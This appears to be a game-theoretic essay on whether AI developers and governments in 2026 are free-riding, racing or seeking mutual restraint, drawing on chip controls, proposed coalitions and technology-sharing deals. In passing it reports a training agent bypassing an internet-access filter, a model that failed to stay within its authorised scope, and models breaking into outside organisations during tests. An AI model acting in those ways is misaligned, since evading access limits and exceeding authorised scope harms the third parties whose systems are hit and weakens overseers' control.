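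The controls also encouraged China to make its own chips. In 2024 its government set up a chip investment fund of about $47 billion, and Huawei now sells AI chips produced in China. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that American rules allowed. MIRI thinks China's progress in replacing foreign suppliers is slow because every stage of production is complex. But if a penalty takes years to persuade a country, the country can use that time to reduce its dependence on the withheld goods.

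China can retaliate as well. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by those already on its lists. China, which dominates the supply of rare earths, responded with broad controls on these metals, which are used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Trade penalties are a weak basis for a pause if the target country can force their withdrawal.

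Chip controls also hurt the countries that impose them, whereas Nordhaus's tariffs benefit club members. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the United States restricted a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The American government later agreed to let Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. A government that earns money from selling access has a reason not to withhold that access later. Bans on imported AI services would be easier to maintain because members' own companies would gain from them, but those companies might also lobby for bans unrelated to safety.

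Rivalry increases the penalty needed. In the trade example, a country that leaves gains 2.5 but loses 9 because nine partners stop trading with it. If being ahead of everyone else is worth another 45, as in an earlier example, the country gains 47.5 by leaving as long as the others keep holding back. The trade penalty would then have to be more than five times as large. A government that expects AI to decide a future war may accept almost any economic penalty.

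### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Countries that do not lead in AI might act first. In 2025 Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, and several co-authors proposed that middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, form a coalition against superintelligence. Members would restrict trade with countries outside the coalition and tighten the restrictions as it grew, hoping that the superpowers would eventually prefer to join.

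Some middle powers have leverage. The chip industry depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. Canada, Mexico and the European Union also bought about half of American goods exports in 2024.

But the early stages of such a coalition would be the hardest. In the trade illustration, a country doesn't benefit from joining until six of the ten are members, and Nordhaus's results also show that a small club can do little to outsiders. Many middle powers rely on the United States for military protection. When the United States imposed tariffs on European goods in 2025, the European Union accepted a rate of 15 percent on most of them and suspended its planned retaliation. Dutch lithography machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where they go.

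A coalition might still have some influence before it could force anyone to join. It could agree on monitoring rules and promise to apply them to its members' companies, so that the United States and China would have something to join if they later wanted a wider agreement.

### Trading technology for restraint

Countries could also reward restraint directly. Stafford and Trager model a deal between two states in which the leader shares some of its AI technology and the laggard does no research. In their model, each state benefits from the AI knowledge it has. At some unknown point, another discovery will produce transformative AI, which permanently benefits the first state to reach it and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both.

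Under the deal, each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one of its older ones with the other state, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on.

In one example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and each discovery has a one in ten chance of producing transformative AI. Under the deal, only the leader does research, so the deal lasts 25 periods on average. Research costs 1 per period, and accidents cost both states an expected 0.25 for each state doing research. The deal halves the losses from accidents, saves the laggard the cost of research and guarantees that the leader arrives first.

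With these numbers, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard's chance of winning is good enough that it prefers to race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. If the harm from losing the race is cut from 4 per period to 1, no deal is possible at any gap, because the leader has less to fear from racing. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of cooperation easier.

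The deal above also depends on ordinary AI advances bringing a moderate immediate benefit. If they bring little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If they are very valuable compared with the risk of accidents, both states race whatever the gap between them.

Stafford and Trager also examine cash payments. A laggard that takes money to stop research falls further behind, so the leader has less and less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard can still return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. In some other cases, though, cash payments work and sharing technology doesn't.

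The deal can sometimes survive poor monitoring. The laggard may not cheat, even when the leader can't see whether it is secretly doing research, if accidents are likely or transformative AI is far away. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at regular intervals instead, though the deal collapses if the leader has nothing new to share.

These results come from a preliminary draft and partly from numerical calculations. The deal restrains only the laggard while the leader keeps working toward transformative AI, so it would reduce the number of dangerous projects without pausing development.

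### Nuclear technology and the risk of spreading capability

Stafford and Trager see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a real example of this deal. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected, including several that could probably have built them within a decade. The final version promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that the number of nuclear states might grow rapidly, but there are only nine today. American and Soviet security guarantees probably also helped limit the spread. Dane Swango, a historian cited in the paper, denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, since the United States did not commit to helping everyone who joined and did help some countries that stayed out.

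Civilian help can also bring a country closer to a weapon. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons and eventually to acquire them. One of the studies also found, however, that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most suppliers then began requiring countries to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving help.

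Civilian and military uses are even harder to separate in AI, because the same model can serve both. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let other countries use its models over the internet without giving them copies. The leader could then cut off a country that broke the agreement, which would be impossible if the country had its own copy. But a user can still train another model on the answers it receives. Access to supervised chips, which MIRI proposes, would reveal less than access to models if inspectors could tell what users were doing with the chips.

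The nuclear bargain also never restrained its two most powerful members, which kept building weapons after 1968. A similar deal for AI would probably suit countries such as Brazil or India better than China. China would have to accept the United States developing the most advanced AI first, and the United States would have to give technology to a rival whose chip purchases it is trying to block.

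### The missing substitute

Companies that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators, because other chemicals did the same job. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute. Scher and colleagues would still allow existing models, self-driving cars and specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, which would preserve some of the commercial benefit. But a specialised system would not replace the next general model for a company that hopes to automate most office work, nor would a weaker system replace a stronger one in a military contest.

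Methods for building equally capable systems safely would be the closest equivalent to the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Developers could keep most of what they wanted and give up only the dangerous methods. The Montreal Protocol's members could tighten their limits as substitutes improved, but the members of an AI agreement would have to start restraining development before they knew whether safe methods were possible.

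## Which game do companies and governments appear to be playing?

Several developers held back for a while in 2026, and company heads and governments had to say whether they wanted a wider slowdown. Their choices are evidence of what they stand to gain and lose only where players with different payoffs would have chosen differently. The table shows how a free-rider, an arms racer (who cares mainly about rank) and a player of an assurance game would respond to the same situations.

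| Situation | Free-rider | Arms racer | Player of an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival holds back | Carries on as before | Uses the chance to pull ahead | Holds back too |
| A rival races | Carries on as before | Races to keep up | Races to keep up |
| Someone proposes a rule for everyone | Accepts it if it can't stay out | Accepts it only if it keeps its rank | Accepts it if it can check on the others |
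| It could slow the rival alone | Does so if it is cheap | Does so even at some cost | Has little need to if the rival would hold back anyway |

The three players look much the same from outside when everyone is racing, so the times when one developer slowed down, or offered to, are more informative.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

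A free-rider would have dropped the pledge whether or not it was ahead, because it wants to avoid the expense. An arms racer would pause only when its lead was safe, which is what the new policy describes. But a company in an assurance game would have made the same change if it expected its rivals to race. So might a company that cared only about safety, because in the pacing model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, slowing down reduces the danger only when the company that slows down is ahead. The change is therefore evidence against simple free-riding, but it does little to distinguish among the other explanations.

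Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, each more dependent on others than the last. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

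Only the first step, bringing in evaluators, was unconditional, and it doesn't slow AI development. It makes sense in an assurance game because evaluators could eventually show rivals that a company was keeping its word. A company trying to free-ride would rather not pay for evaluators, and one in an arms race would worry that they might expose its secrets.

OpenAI's reply is the clearest case of reciprocity in the record. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But the promise OpenAI matched required little sacrifice, and nobody had offered a limit on speed for others to match.

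The other endorsements committed the companies to less. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A free-rider could say the same thing without giving anything up. Keeping capabilities from the public also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased system.

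Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that one of them is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years. Rivals may find Accenture less reassuring than an evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that says it takes no money from AI companies.

Amodei also wants a law, and argued in September that regulation would cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". If every developer were playing an assurance game, each would hold back once it had proof that the others were doing so. His call for a law suggests that he expects at least one rival to race even if everyone else slows down, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would.

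Meta and Nvidia opposed a slowdown. World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a commentary in a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, attributes their opposition to self-interest and notes that Meta has never broken into the top three developers. Freezing the rankings would keep a follower from catching up, so Meta's position fits that of a company trailing in an arms race. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed out that the company had delayed a model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can delay one of its models and still want the race to continue.

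Nvidia's incentives differ from those of the AI developers. It sells chips to most of them, so it loses sales when they all hold back and does well whoever wins. Its preferences resemble those in a deadlock game.

### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face breach in July had forced the company to pause its training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

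In September an agent in training got past a filter meant to limit its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

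Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Any of the three players would have stopped to repair a system that was attacking other people's computers, because its developer risks lawsuits, lost customers and a government investigation whatever its rivals do. OpenAI probably gained more than it lost by holding back during those weeks, as the United States did by giving up CFCs.

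A company's condition for resuming training is a better clue to which game it is playing than the pause itself. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It did not say it would wait for Anthropic or Google, or restart if they continued.

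Rivals' reactions are more revealing, and in public they kept releasing models. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the frontier to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that no formal agreement existed. Unlike in motor racing, nobody was enforcing the slowdown. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, DeepSeek released a test version of its V4 Flash on 21 August, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

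This fits a free-rider or an arms racer better than a player of an assurance game, but the evidence is weak. Companies trained most of those models before the pause. A company that expects its rival to resume work in two weeks also has little reason to stop, even if it would gladly join a lasting pause.

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain as a repair after an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building its next flagship model, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and was moving dozens of engineers, and then more than 100 other employees, from capability work to safety and security. Smaller experiments continued. The company said it would wait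 longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

A free-rider would not have delayed, and an arms racer would have done so only if it felt well ahead. A player of an assurance game might delay as an opening move. In the pacing model, a company with a small lead loses little by trying this, even if its rival keeps racing. But the delay also fits a company that thinks training the next model now would be too dangerous for itself, whatever anyone else does. Amodei's condition for ending the delay concerns Anthropic's own security, which suggests this second explanation.

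A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A developer gives up less by proposing limits for everyone than by delaying its own work. By 4 December it was too early to tell whether any developer would match what Anthropic had done.

### The companies' attitude to China

The same companies that talk of coordination at home want to stay ahead of China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. He therefore wants to keep that lead "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*) by restricting chip exports and protecting models from theft.

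This limit leaves little time. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two". Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so even one extra year would exceed the lead by five months, unless the lead grew or China also slowed down.

The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the model of Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's proposal and places it in the world they call Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. The column points out that Subversion ends when the laggard fears losing control more, not when it has fewer chips. The model's formulas support this claim once the leader is well ahead, because widening the gap further then makes a mutual pause slightly harder to reach.

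In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. These are the choices of a player in an arms race that thinks the risk is manageable and would stop regardless of what its rivals did if it thought otherwise.

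### Washington and Beijing

President Trump refused to slow down. Within three days of Amodei's September essay he called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and he repeated that whoever wins AI wins. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". A free-rider would have let China spend its money on caution, and a player of an assurance game would have offered to slow down if China did. Trump's public reason for refusing was that the US must come first, which fits an arms race.

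Taken literally, Bessent's remark means that winning would bring the largest possible advantage. That makes an agreement harder to reach, but in Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched states could still reach one if they feared losing control enough.

China's government also rejected the calls. World Journal reports that Chinese officials described them as a delaying tactic by American AI companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which saw them as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

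A country that is behind gains when the leader slows down, so if China were racing to win or free-riding, it might have welcomed Amodei's proposal and continued its own development. But the proposal also included tighter chip controls, which would hurt China whether or not American companies slowed down. China's rejection is therefore better evidence that it dislikes the package than that it would refuse to hold back on equal terms.

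Chinese leaders have also made statements that fit an assurance game. According to a World Journal commentary, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July that countries should watch AI systems for dangerous behaviour, maintain human control and write international rules for advanced AI. He did not offer to slow down. The commentary suggests that the party has its own reason to worry, since misuse of AI could weaken its hold on the country.

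On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes promises of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no terms on the pace of development. Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed slowing down, signed alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which had asked for it. All three kinds of player would sign such a document. Its undemanding terms made it easy to join, as with the Paris Agreement.

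The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. They discussed it during trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Handling AI alongside tariffs at least lets them trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the summit Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue.

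Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, a week before a further summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against overestimating how far their interests would align. He did not list limits on development.

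An incident channel fits an arms race in which the rivals share a danger. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles. Countries that free-ride on one another's climate policy don't need such a channel, because their emissions won't be mistaken for an attack.

According to The New Indian Express, the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where they were harder to detect. If the dialogue follows that pattern, the first limits will cover things both governments can observe. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which World Journal describes as the widest point of agreement, would be easy to endorse, but compliance would be hard to check.

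### What the players and commentators call the game

Most people who named the game in 2026 called it a prisoner's dilemma, but they often described something else. Axios calls it the classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down while any lab that slows alone risks defeat, but that is equally true of an assurance game. The two games differ in what a lab would do if it knew that all the others had stopped, and the employees' statement that no lab can slow alone doesn't cover that case. Demis Hassabis addressed it in January, when he said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. His answer fits an assurance game, though it was an easy one to give.

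World Journal finds prisoner's dilemmas between the two countries, between the labs, and between chip suppliers and their customers. By its definition, nobody in a prisoner's dilemma will slow down without a firm guarantee that others won't take advantage. It recommends a hotline, incident reports and a minimum of trust. Those remedies suit an assurance game better than a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which a player would race even if it trusted its rival to hold back.

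Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell and former chief economist of the World Bank, also begins with the prisoner's dilemma. Companies acting alone may produce the worst outcome for everyone, and coordination among them may not be enough because China could pull ahead. He wants the United States to seek a global agreement, but he thinks it need not race ahead if it fails to get one, which is not how a player in a prisoner's dilemma would reason. He argues that a monopoly may be more dangerous than a rival, since the United States, the only country to use atomic bombs in war, did so when no other country had them.

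That history is a single case, and the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by racing. Still, a government that agreed with Basu would value sole control of AI less, which would change its payoffs.

Others compared AI development to an arms race or to nuclear weapons. David Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, calls AI "the modern-day arms race". Axios reported that two of the OpenAI employees who signed the July statement made nuclear comparisons. Leo Gao compared rapid AI progress to a runaway chain reaction. Alex Zhao compared the contest to the Manhattan Project and worried that governments afraid of losing it would accept the risk of catastrophe. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

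Some commentators doubt that there is a close race. *America First*, a newsletter article, starts from the claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model and discusses whether it could therefore slow down alone. On that view, the need for a global agreement depends on how likely China is to overtake. Bauschard asks what a lead would consist of, since one country might have the best model while the other has more factories and robots using slightly older ones. He also warns that China could respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting before it lost the chance, in which case trying to win would bring on the conflict.

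Amodei describes a different kind of competition, which he calls a race to the top. He tells people who join Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff and reputation would push developers toward caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race to superintelligence to lead on safety, and so draws others into both the race to superintelligence and the race on safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

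### How much conduct can reveal

The record shifts the odds between the games only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks the companies are equally likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and expects them to continue development during a rival's short pause 90 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma and 60 percent in an assurance game. Seeing them continue raises the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50 to 60 percent. If companies would match a promise to admit evaluators 60 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma and 90 percent in an assurance game, OpenAI's reply lowers it back to 50 percent.

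Stated reasons are even weaker evidence, because a call for restraint can be profitable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for restraint while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A freeze would protect a leader's position, and critics think it could create a cartel. Refusals can be strategic too, since admitting fear of AI would weaken a government's position in negotiations.

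Some positions are harder to explain as self-interest. In November Amodei opposed letting companies escape liability for harm by complying with an AI law, and said that states should be free to regulate more strictly in most areas. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, but they would also cost smaller rivals money, so they don't show whether the motive is self-interest.

Outsiders also can't see what companies hold back. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own research looks more restrained than one that releases a weaker model, although it may be further ahead.

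They also can't see what leaders believe about the danger. Basu reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. In the earlier illustration of two rival powers, a company with that estimate would be in an assurance game and one with an estimate of 3 percent would be in a prisoner's dilemma, but either would race against a rival it didn't trust.

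Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test than most events of 2026. If OpenAI or Google postponed a large training run before then, with no accident to explain the delay, reciprocity would be the most likely reason. If they used those weeks to pull ahead, outsiders might not find out until the next models appeared.
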